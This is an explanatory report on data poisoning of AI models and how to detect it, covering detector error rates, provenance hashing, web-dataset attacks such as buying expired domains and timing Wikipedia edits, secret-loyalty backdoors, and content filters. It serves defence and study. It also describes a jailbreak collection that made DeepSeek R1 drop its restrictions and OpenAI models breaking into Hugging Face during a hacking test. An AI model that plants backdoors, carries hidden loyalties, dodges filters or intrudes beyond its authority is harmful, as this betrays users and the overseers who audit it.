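# Detecting Poisoned Training Data, and What Detection Means for Data Governance Duties

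## What poisoned training data is and what a detector can get wrong

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change how an AI model behaves. Researchers have studied it for more than a decade, first in small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam) and more recently in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Detecting it means finding the harmful examples in a dataset or signs that a trained model learned from them. Both are hard because the harmful examples may be a tiny part of the dataset and attackers usually try to make them look ordinary.

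A model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the wanted answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this with new examples millions or billions of times. The wanted answer is a label such as "stop sign" for a photo classifier, or the next piece of text for an LLM reading web pages. Nothing in this procedure separates honest examples from dishonest ones. A misleading example changes the weights just as a good one does, and enough of them changing the weights in the same direction will have a lasting effect on the model.

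The kind of mark poisoning leaves depends on what the attacker wants. The oldest aim is to make a model less accurate overall. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) traces this aim back to work on support vector machines, an early kind of classifier, in which carefully crafted training points raised the error rate on new data. An attacker can also leave overall accuracy alone and target one input or subject, so that the model answers well on everything except, for example, a particular politician. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that such attacks are harder to detect because performance hardly drops. A routine accuracy test will probably catch a general loss of accuracy, but it has little chance of catching a wrong answer that the model gives to only one question in a million.

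A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, date the first demonstration in deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in a training set to make a classifier misread signs with stickers. Early backdoors in language models used a meaningless string such as "cf" as the trigger. Later ones used a sentence structure or a topic, which leaves no odd word to search for. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

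### Where the poison sits

Developers train an LLM in stages, and each stage has its own data. Pretraining uses enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to contribute. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a job with a much smaller set of worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) rates fine-tuning as particularly vulnerable, since far less data is enough to shift the model there. (On the other hand, a fine-tuning set is sometimes small enough for a person to read.)

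Human-preference data consists of pairs of model answers, each with a record of which answer a human rater preferred. Developers use it to steer the model towards helpful and harmless replies. A dishonest rater can poison this data just by choosing between two ordinary answers, so scanning the text alone would not reveal the poisoning.

Poison also differs in whether its labels are wrong. If a photo of a dog is labelled "cat", a person looking through the set can spot the error. Clean-label poison carries the label a careful human would give, but the attacker has changed the content. For example, the attacker might alter pixels so slightly that the photo still plainly shows a dog, while the model encodes it as something closer to a cat. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning datasets using verified examples, notes that this kind passes inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.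 A reviewer who finds that every label in a sample is correct has therefore ruled out mislabelled poison in that sample, but not clean-label poison.

Fendley and colleagues found that some papers call poison "stealthy" when it is hard to detect, and others when it makes up a small fraction of the data, which are separate properties. They also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model, so a clean dataset doesn't protect against it.

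### Indicators, flags and findings

An indicator is a measurable property of data or of a model that is more common when poisoning has occurred. A flag is a detector's output marking one example, source or dataset as suspicious. A finding is a conclusion, reached after investigation, about whether poisoning has been established.

Suppose a rare string of characters appears in forty documents, all from one website. The clustering is an indicator. If a detector has a rule for clusters of that size, it raises a flag. An investigator then looks at the website and learns either that the string comes from a page template the site's owner has used for years, or that a single new account inserted it into all forty pages last month. The investigator can record a finding only after learning this, and if a new account inserted the string, the finding still needs evidence that the person meant to affect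 a model.

People often confuse indicators of poisoning, such as a detector's flags, with findings, and this leads to errors in both directions. Clean data also produces flags, and their number depends on a chosen threshold, so an engineer can double it without any change in the data. An organisation that treats flags as findings will throw away good examples and may accuse an innocent contributor. The opposite error is to treat a scan with no flags as a finding that the dataset is clean, when the detector may just be unable to detect the kind of poison present.

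### Counting a detector's errors

Take a dataset of 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned, and a detector that produces this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all examples that are poisoned, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The one it missed is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 9 of 108, or one in twelve.

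That last number surprises people. A detector that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags only 10% of the clean data sounds as if its flags should usually be right, and eleven times out of twelve they are wrong. The reason is that there are 99 times as many clean examples as poisoned ones, so a small share of the clean ones outnumbers nearly all of the poisoned ones. In general, with prevalence $p$,

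$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times p}{\text{TPR} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1-p)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If 500 of the 1,000 examples had been poisoned, the same detector would have flagged 450 of them along with 50 clean ones, and its precision would have been 90%. A precision figure from a laboratory test full of poison is thus no guide to a dataset with hardly any. Overall accuracy is worse still as a measure: a "detector" that never flags anything is right about 99% of the examples in the table.

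Researchers can fill in a table like this because they planted the poison and know where it is. Someone who checks a real dataset sees only the bottom row, 108 flagged and 892 not flagged, and has to estimate the rest.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence of how often real datasets contain poison or what it looks like, and much of that evidence concerns web search instead. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and a page they find that way can shape the answer without ever having been training data, so a scan of the training data would not find it. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the article's title, that speed points to search, since developers do not retrain their models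 overnight. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies the effect systematically on data voids, topics about which little reliable material exists.

Three cases come up most often as examples of real data poisoning. The earliest is a report about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) give the first-hand account in *Poison in the Pipeline*. Pliny, who writes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), had put a collection of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some months later, R1 dropped its restrictions when a user asked it to look up Pliny's work and act on it, apparently with no live internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 had trained on the collection.

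They showed the behaviour but inferred its cause from the output, without inspecting DeepSeek's training data. In a related case involving Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, Pliny credited the model's search tool, and a security researcher quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* classed it as prompt injection, meaning instructions that reach a model through text it reads while answering. That explanation doesn't apply to DeepSeek if R1 really was offline, but the request might still have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, without the planted text. To find out, someone would have to train the same model without the collection and repeat the request, which nobody outside DeepSeek could do.

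The Pravda network, a large group of websites that automatically republish pro-Russian material in many languages, has left much more evidence. The idea that it exists to feed LLMs comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group. The group counted articles on ten of the network's 97 sites over 48 hours each and scaled up to more than 3.6 million a year. This estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied over half of the sample, and the site aimed at the United States, which was not in the sample, published more in 48 hours than all ten together. Still, the volume is clearly huge, and hardly anyone reads the articles. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024.

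The American Sunlight Project inferred from the volume of content, the poor design and the lack of human readers that the intended audience was automated. It named this tactic "LLM grooming" and considered it the most likely of three compatible motives. The other two were to saturate the internet and to make claims seem truer by having them appear in many places. The group's press release was less careful and referred to the likelihood that the content "is flooding" training data.

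Most of the evidence people cite concerns chatbots' answers, and the figures vary widely. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the ratings company NewsGuard, reported that ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, collected 416 answers from four chatbots and found that 5% supported disinformation and 8% cited Pravda sites, nearly always after narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The Global Disinformation Index (2026), in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, deliberately chose thinly covered topics and got about 70% from each of two models. Most recently, Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, reported from a much larger automated audit that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda far less than earlier work suggested.

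These results mostly reflect which questions the researchers asked. They are also weak evidence about training, because an answer alone rarely shows whether the claim came from the model's weights or from a search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's election and found sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. It attributes the gap mainly to retrieval.

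*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, takes the closest look at training data itself. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda items by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It could not test whether any model had learned from them, because the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a cutoff of December 2023, before most of the articles existed. Tests with older material gave mixed results. The model completed a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. DFRLab states that training data "has already been compromised", which goes further than its evidence on Pravda.

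Poison Fountain is open about its intent. The project's own website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as quoted in Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026). The campaign began in January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links that lead AI companies' web crawlers to a stream of bad training data, reportedly computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The claim that its members work for major American AI companies rests on one anonymous source who spoke to *The Register*. It is not known how many sites joined, whether developers filtered the material out or whether any model got worse. By August the idea had grown into what TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* called a movement. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) credits such groups with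 an AI search summary announcing that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but this looks like another case where the false claim came through search rather than training data.

No reliable figure exists for how often poisoning happens. DFRLab calls the problem "extremely challenging to study or evaluate systematically". Developers rarely publish their training data, and poisoning that works as intended goes uncounted. Lists of incidents don't help much either. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) presents four prominent real-world cases, but one is a research study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, and another includes work on the image collection LAION in which, as *SAGE* describes it, researchers showed what an attacker *could* have controlled. Anyone checking a dataset therefore has to guess the prevalence $p$ in the formula above, and any precision they calculate from it is also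 a guess.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains from the training data because of who runs them and why, without needing proof that the articles had ever changed a model. Those developers already knew the source. It is much harder to act on a flag against an unfamiliar source when it comes from a detector that may be wrong eleven times in twelve. An organisation therefore needs to know how far it can trust such a detector for each kind of poison and size of dataset, and what it must do after a flag, whether under its own rules or under a law such as the EU's AI Act.

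## Checking where the data came from and whether it was changed

TildeOpen's developers could remove the Pravda network's articles without a detector because they knew which website each page came from. A provenance check applies that kind of knowledge to a whole dataset. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who could change it and what anyone did to it. The check compares the data with this record, so nobody has to judge whether an example looks harmful.

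### From a list of sources to a log

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a chatbot for customer support. It starts by listing its sources, who can write to each one, and which version it will use:

| Source | Who can write to it | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Almost anyone | Snapshot of 1 June |
| Model answers from a contractor | The contractor's staff | File delivered on 12 May |
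| Past support chats | Every customer, and staff with database access | Export of 3 June |

The middle column is easy to fill in too narrowly. Support chats, for example, contain text from every customer who sent a message, even though they look like internal data.

Fixing a version means everyone works from one saved copy rather than a source that keeps changing. The company then computes a cryptographic hash of each copy. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and changing even a comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so if today's hash matches the one recorded earlier, the file is the same.

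The company repeats the comparison at every hand-over: when the contractor's file arrives, when an engineer copies it to the training machines, and when training starts. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering. A single hash for the whole file doesn't locate the change, but a separate hash for each example does, and each hash takes only 32 bytes. The company must keep the recorded hashes where people who can edit the data can't reach them, or an intruder could replace both the data and the hashes. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists digital signatures as a further measure. The contractor signs the file with a secret key, and the company can then verify who sent it.

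Developers usually change data before training on it, for example by removing duplicates, filtering, translating or reformatting, and each step legitimately changes the hash. For every step, the log therefore needs to record the hashes of the input and output, the program's version and settings, any random seed, and who ran it. An auditor can then rerun the step and check whether the output matches. Most organisations would probably fail to keep a log this complete. Google Cloud says that AI training is often a series of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, and that tools for managing datasets are less mature than those for code.

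### How web data changes after someone has vetted it

In most early work on poisoning, researchers assumed that an attacker could alter the training set and studied what would follow. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set.

The first, split-view poisoning, affects large image datasets that are published as lists of web addresses with captions. Maintainers don't distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user has to download them. The images may have changed since the maintainer saw them. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys an expired one decides what its old addresses return.

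At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. Carlini and colleagues also worked out what $1,000 would buy:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
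| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | at least 0.02% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed to poisoning, since more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was already exposed on the day it came out, because compiling it had taken nearly a year.

Even these small shares are large enough to matter. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and got the trained model to misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They also bought a few expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months, they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

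The other method, frontrunning, affects datasets built from periodic snapshots. Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on a page when it was copied. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could edit a page shortly before it was copied. From past edit histories, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could be poisoned this way. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The estimates ignore account bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, so the real figures would be lower.

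Hashing closes the split-view weakness. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image along with its address, and the download tool discards anything that doesn't match. Hashing does nothing against frontrunning, because the vandalised snapshot is the official version and matches its own hash. A delay helps against frontrunning by giving trusted moderators time to correct the snapshot. On the English Wikipedia, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors revert in time from 50% to 90%.

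After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to verify them. Three large datasets released after the paper still had none. Download scripts also don't always check the hashes that datasets publish. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

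In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two datasets for images that had changed on domains with new owners and found nothing malicious. The campaigns that have attracted attention since then, the Pravda network and Poison Fountain, publish material that is bad from the start and isn't swapped later, so checking hashes would reveal no mismatch.

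### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash means that the data has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but it does not show that the data was harmless at that point. A contractor who writes poisoned answers can sign the file, and it will still pass the company's hash and signature checks.

The DeepSeek R1 case would be an example, if Figueroa and Pliny are right. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat it as an established attack, which is more than the public evidence supports. But if R1 did train on Pliny's collection, DeepSeek downloaded exactly what Pliny had published, so every hash would have matched. The list of who can write to each source would have been more useful, since almost anyone can create a public code repository. Open write access doesn't prove poisoning either, but it gives a reviewer a reason to examine a source more closely. Once data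 has been flagged, the list also helps an investigator find what else came from the same account.

Common Crawl is even harder to check, because no curator vets its pages and there is no trusted original to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues mention the option of trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, which would make an attack more expensive. But the Pravda network has many sites, so its content might well pass a crude version of that test.

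Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless edits. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC-3M images, downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, for instance because a website had resized or re-encoded them. If practically all of these changes were harmless, the false-positive rate among images still online was about 62%.

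If an attacker had spent $1,000 to replace 0.08% of CC-3M, about 2,600 images, the hashes would catch all of them, but only about one flag in 700 would be right. Nobody will investigate 1.8 million flags, so the download tool discards the flagged images, and the user is left with a third of the original dataset.

A perceptual hash stays the same when an image changes only slightly, so using one would keep more of the data. But Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on one, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same hash as the original. Storing one central copy of the data avoids the problem where cost, privacy and copyright allow.

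The 62% figure comes from web pages that many people edited over five years. A company's own saved and locked copy of a file should not change at all, so any mismatch needs an explanation.

### Datasets that carry malicious code

A dataset can also do harm before any model has learned from it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in in July 2026 at the company, which runs a popular site for sharing models and datasets. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the machines that process uploads, exploiting weaknesses in a feature that lets a dataset bring its own loading program and in the handling of a dataset's configuration file. It then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's own models in an internal test of hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face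 found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

The harmful part was code that ran as soon as the software processed the dataset, so this was not data poisoning. Poisoned examples have no effect until a model trains on them. The two problems need different checks. A scanner that reads the examples may run too late to stop the code, because the loading software has already run it. Opening the dataset on an isolated machine limits the damage the code can do, but it doesn't remove any poisoned examples. Anyone who receives an unfamiliar dataset should therefore disable the code that comes with it and open it in isolation before checking for poison.

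This kind of break-in could still lead to poisoning, since an intruder with enough access could rewrite stored datasets. Users who had recorded hashes beforehand and kept them elsewhere could check their copies without relying on the company's investigation.

### Tamper-proof records of all training data

These checks all cover only data that somebody has listed. An employee of an AI company, or a hacker with an employee's access, might slip extra examples into a training run without listing them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers what it would take to prevent this. The main worry is a secret loyalty, where a model covertly works for a particular person or group. The author thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI is as good as human experts at AI research, because a model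 with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to its successors.

Under what the note calls Plan A, an AI company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for a different one, audits the trained model for hidden behaviour, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Plan B omits the data record. The author suspects that the leading companies currently follow neither plan and only run audits.

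The record gives the defender two extra chances. The company can filter out poison before training, and it can keep the data to guide the audit afterwards. For example, an auditor who finds a strange phrase repeated in the training data can try that phrase on the model. Without the data, the auditor has only the model, and the hidden behaviour may appear only after a password that the attacker chose and few people would guess. The author expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end.

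*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides some evidence for this, though Lamerton and Roger had both commented on the Forethought note, so the two works aren't wholly independent. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage violence or sabotage in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views in that direction. They then tried five ways of drawing out the loyalty by prompting the model, without inspecting its weights. None worked when the auditor did not know which politician was involved, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger the behaviour. Knowing the politician raised the best result to 17%.

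Reading the training data worked better. An AI monitor that rated samples of the data picked out poisoned conversations, though its precision fell as Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison. This supports the claim that a defender is much better off with the data than without it. It doesn't show that having the data would be enough, since even their most diluted mix had one poisoned conversation in 32, far more than an attacker needs. They also didn't test audits that examine a model's internals, which Plan B would allow.

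Forethought also describes ways around Plan A. An attacker who can see a half-trained model might generate innocent-looking data that pushes the model in the direction the attacker wants. One who can repeatedly test data against the company's filter might find some that gets through. Forethought suggests treating data created during training with extra caution and restricting who knows how the filter works.

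Outsiders must also take the record on trust. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that developers publish claims about their training data without proof. Its proposal is based on the public logs that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Anyone can inspect these logs, and their entries can't be deleted. A similar log for datasets would expose a maintainer who gave different users different versions. It would not prove that a model was trained on the logged data, but Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes a small demonstration of how to do that, which used security chips to link the inputs of a fine-tuning run cryptographically to the resulting model.

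Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it would cost a leading AI company to record everything. Forethought says only that companies may need to start building the infrastructure well in advance. The hashes would add little to the cost, since those for the five billion images of LAION-5B would take up 160 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images themselves. Most of the expense would probably come from storing the data and making every engineer's improvised step go through the log. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will bring about enough investment in such defences. Forethought's author is more hopeful, because AI may do much of the engineering by the time the danger is serious, but thinks companies are most likely to go without the record if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

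## Scanning the examples before any model is trained on them

A contractor's poisoned file passes every provenance check if it has a valid signature, so the next step is to look at the examples themselves. A content filter gives each example a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. It doesn't need a model trained on the dataset, so a company can run it as soon as the data arrives. Filters fall into several families, each of which relies on the poison having a particular property, such as odd wording or repetitive answers, and misses poison that lacks it.

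### Unusual words and surprising sentences

The simplest filters count words. Suppose a company wants to train a program to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and half of the reviews in its dataset are positive. For each word, the filter finds the $n$ reviews that contain it, calculates the share $\hat{p}$ that are positive, and compares this with the share $p_0$ in the whole dataset:

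$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The result, called a z-score, measures how far the word's share is from what chance would produce. If the meaningless string "cf" appears in 50 reviews and all of them are positive, its z-score is about 7, a score that would almost never occur by chance. The filter then flags every review that contains a high-scoring word.

This works if the trigger is a distinct word that always comes with the same label. But ordinary words also tend to appear with one label. If "excellent" appears in 2,000 reviews and 90% of them are positive, its z-score is about 36, far above that of "cf", so a person has to decide which associations make sense. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, mention an earlier filter that also calculated z-scores for sentence structures,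 but object that it needs a lot of computation and misses other subtle triggers.

Most text used to train LLMs has no labels. A filter can instead compare each word's frequency in the training data with its frequency in a trusted collection of similar text. This might expose a trigger that is a made-up word, but probably not one that consists of ordinary words or a topic.

Other filters use perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. The model gives each word $w_i$ a probability based on the words before it, and for a text of $N$ words the perplexity is

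$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely words. A random string in the middle of a sentence raises the sentence's perplexity. ONION, a well-known filter, deletes each word in turn and flags the word if its removal lowers the perplexity.

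In tests by Chen and colleagues, ONION caught every example with a rare-word trigger, but it also flagged 59% to 85% of the clean examples. They used the setting that ONION's developers describe for unfamiliar data, which treats any drop in perplexity as suspicious. A stricter setting would flag fewer clean examples, but a language model also assigns low probability to names, technical terms and typing errors.

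No setting helps if the poison is less surprising than the clean data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied poisoned data that also improves a model's score on a standard test, which gives developers a reason to use it. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small older language model, and allowed the filter to flag at most 5% of clean examples:

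| Task | Median perplexity of clean examples | Median perplexity of poisoned examples | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 2.8% |
| Judging the sentiment of tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0% |
| Answering harmless requests that sound risky | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0% |

Flagging 5% of examples at random would have done better than the scan. The triggers were certain topics and a change in the format of the answer options, so they didn't garble the text. The poisoned tweets were also much more fluent than typical tweets.

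Wu and colleagues suggest that flagging the *least* surprising examples may work better. In the second and third tasks, a randomly chosen poisoned example was less surprising than a randomly chosen clean one more than 90% of the time. But someone checking an unfamiliar dataset doesn't know whether to flag the most or the least surprising examples, and flagging both would flag more clean examples.

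### Grouping responses by their words

A fine-tuning example usually has a prompt and a response. Most filters search the prompt for a trigger, but Chen and colleagues proposed one that looks mainly at the response. They reasoned that a backdoor has to produce a particular output, so poisoned responses will often share words even when the trigger is subtle. In one of their examples, "Get out of my way!" follows translations of sentences on unrelated subjects.

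The filter starts by setting aside responses that look normal. A small reference model, trained by someone else for the same task, answers every prompt. Software then splits each response in the dataset into sentences and calculates the percentage of each sentence's two-word sequences that also appear in the reference answer. The whole response gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, so a long, correct translation can't hide one malicious sentence. Responses that score below 10 out of 100 go on to the next stage.

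There, the filter turns each remaining response into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, using TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the weight of word $t$ in response $d$ is

$$w(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is how often the word appears in the response, $N$ is the number of responses, and $\text{df}(t)$ is how many of them contain the word. Among 1,000 responses, one occurrence of a word that appears in all of them has a weight of 0. If only 50 responses contain the word, the weight is about 3.0. Two responses therefore count as similar if they share less common words, while "the" hardly matters.

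An algorithm called k-means then sorts the responses into groups around central points. It tries up to ten groups and stops where adding another would barely make them tighter. Clean responses cover many subjects, so they form a loose group, while responses with the same malicious sentence form a tight one. The filter labels the loosest group clean and all the others poisoned.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two Chinese–English translation datasets, IWSLT2017 and WMT18, and on CoQA, a set of questions and answers. They planted rare strings, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", and a particular sentence structure as triggers. The filter caught the following shares of the poisoned examples:

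| Dataset | Rare strings | Pairs of interjections | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| WMT18 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| CoQA | 96.1% | 95.9% | 98.2% |

The false-positive rate was 0.0% in all nine tests. Filtering the data before fine-tuning reduced the rate of malicious outputs on inputs containing the trigger from between 80% and 99% to zero.

The stated poisoning rates were 1% for strings, 2% for interjections and 5% for sentence structure. However, the published scores for the translation tests imply that the 1% rate applied to each of three strings and the 2% rate to each of three interjection pairs. The totals were therefore about 3% for strings and 6% for interjections, which makes the poisoning easier to detect than the stated rates suggest.

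The filter needs both stages. On a sample of 10,000 translations, the reference model alone wrongly flagged about 15% of clean examples. Clustering alone wrongly flagged 23% to 44% of clean examples when 1% of the sample was poisoned, but none when 2% or 5% was. With 100 poisoned examples in the sample, the reference model flagged all of them and about 1,455 clean ones. Passing only the flagged examples to clustering raised the poisoned share from 1% to over 6%.

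The filter is less reliable on clean data. It labels every group but the loosest as poisoned, so it flags something whenever it finds two or more groups, even if there is no poison. On untouched data, it flagged 4.74% of IWSLT2017, 0.04% of WMT18 and 9.42% of CoQA. These figures matter more than the 0.0% to anyone checking a real dataset, which may well contain no poison.

Results also varied when poison was scarce. In one run at the 1% poisoning rate, the filter caught only 65.4% of the examples with rare strings. That is close to two thirds, so the filter may have put one of the three malicious outputs in the clean group.

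The method has two further limits. First, it needs tasks with predictable answers. Two good translations of a sentence share many phrases, but two good replies to "write me a story" may share almost none, so the reference model would mark nearly everything as suspicious, a problem Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Second, clustering takes a lot of memory. Their machine had 256 gigabytes and still couldn't cluster all of IWSLT2017 without the first stage, and pretraining datasets are far larger.

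They also didn't test an adaptive attacker, who would know that the filter looks for shared words and could phrase the malicious response differently each time.

### Rewording the text

Some filters make small changes to a text and measure how its probability changes. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, hide 10% of the words and let a language model fill the gaps. They do this about 50 times for each text. A second model then calculates the log probability of the original $x$ and of each reworded version $\tilde{x}_i$, and the filter takes the difference:

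$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

It adjusts $d$ for how much the reworded versions vary, and flags the text if the result is small. Rewording usually makes natural text less probable, since the original words already fit together well. Peng and colleagues found that the drop was smaller for text containing a trigger, probably because a sentence forced into an odd structure or style is already improbable, so rewording lowers its probability less.

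They report results as AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. On restaurant and business reviews, offensive tweets and Covid news, the filter scored as follows:

| Trigger | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Poetic style | 0.87 | 0.96 |
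| Formal style | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Rare words | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The filter beat ONION in all 21 comparisons. It does best when the trigger changes the whole text and worst when the attacker adds only a few words. But an AUROC of 0.83 doesn't measure how much poison the filter would catch at a 1% false positive rate. The filter also has to rewrite and score every text about 50 times, which is feasible for a fine-tuning set but hardly for trillions of words of web text.

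A company could skip detection and reword the whole dataset to try to destroy any triggers. When Wu and colleagues had three LLMs rewrite poisoned examples, the rewriting removed all the rare-string triggers and almost all the invisible-character ones. A trigger based on the format of the answer options always survived, and one based on a topic survived in over 99% of examples.

Chen and colleagues translated prompts into another language and back. The backdoor still worked 58% to 99% of the time, partly because the malicious responses remained in the dataset.

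### Asking a language model to review the data

An LLM can also review the examples. A person writes criteria for a good example, software sends each example to the LLM with these criteria, and the filter flags those the LLM rates poorly. This relies on the harm being visible to a reader. Lamerton and Roger's AI monitor had some success, but it was used to detect conversations that encouraged violence or sabotage.

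In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran a harder test by mixing 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean maths questions and answers, as if members of the public had contributed them. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary maths material but were meant to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. The LLM judge rated each example on criteria including relevance, safety and privacy. It caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Since about 2% of all the examples were poisoned, flagging examples at random would have been slightly more precise.

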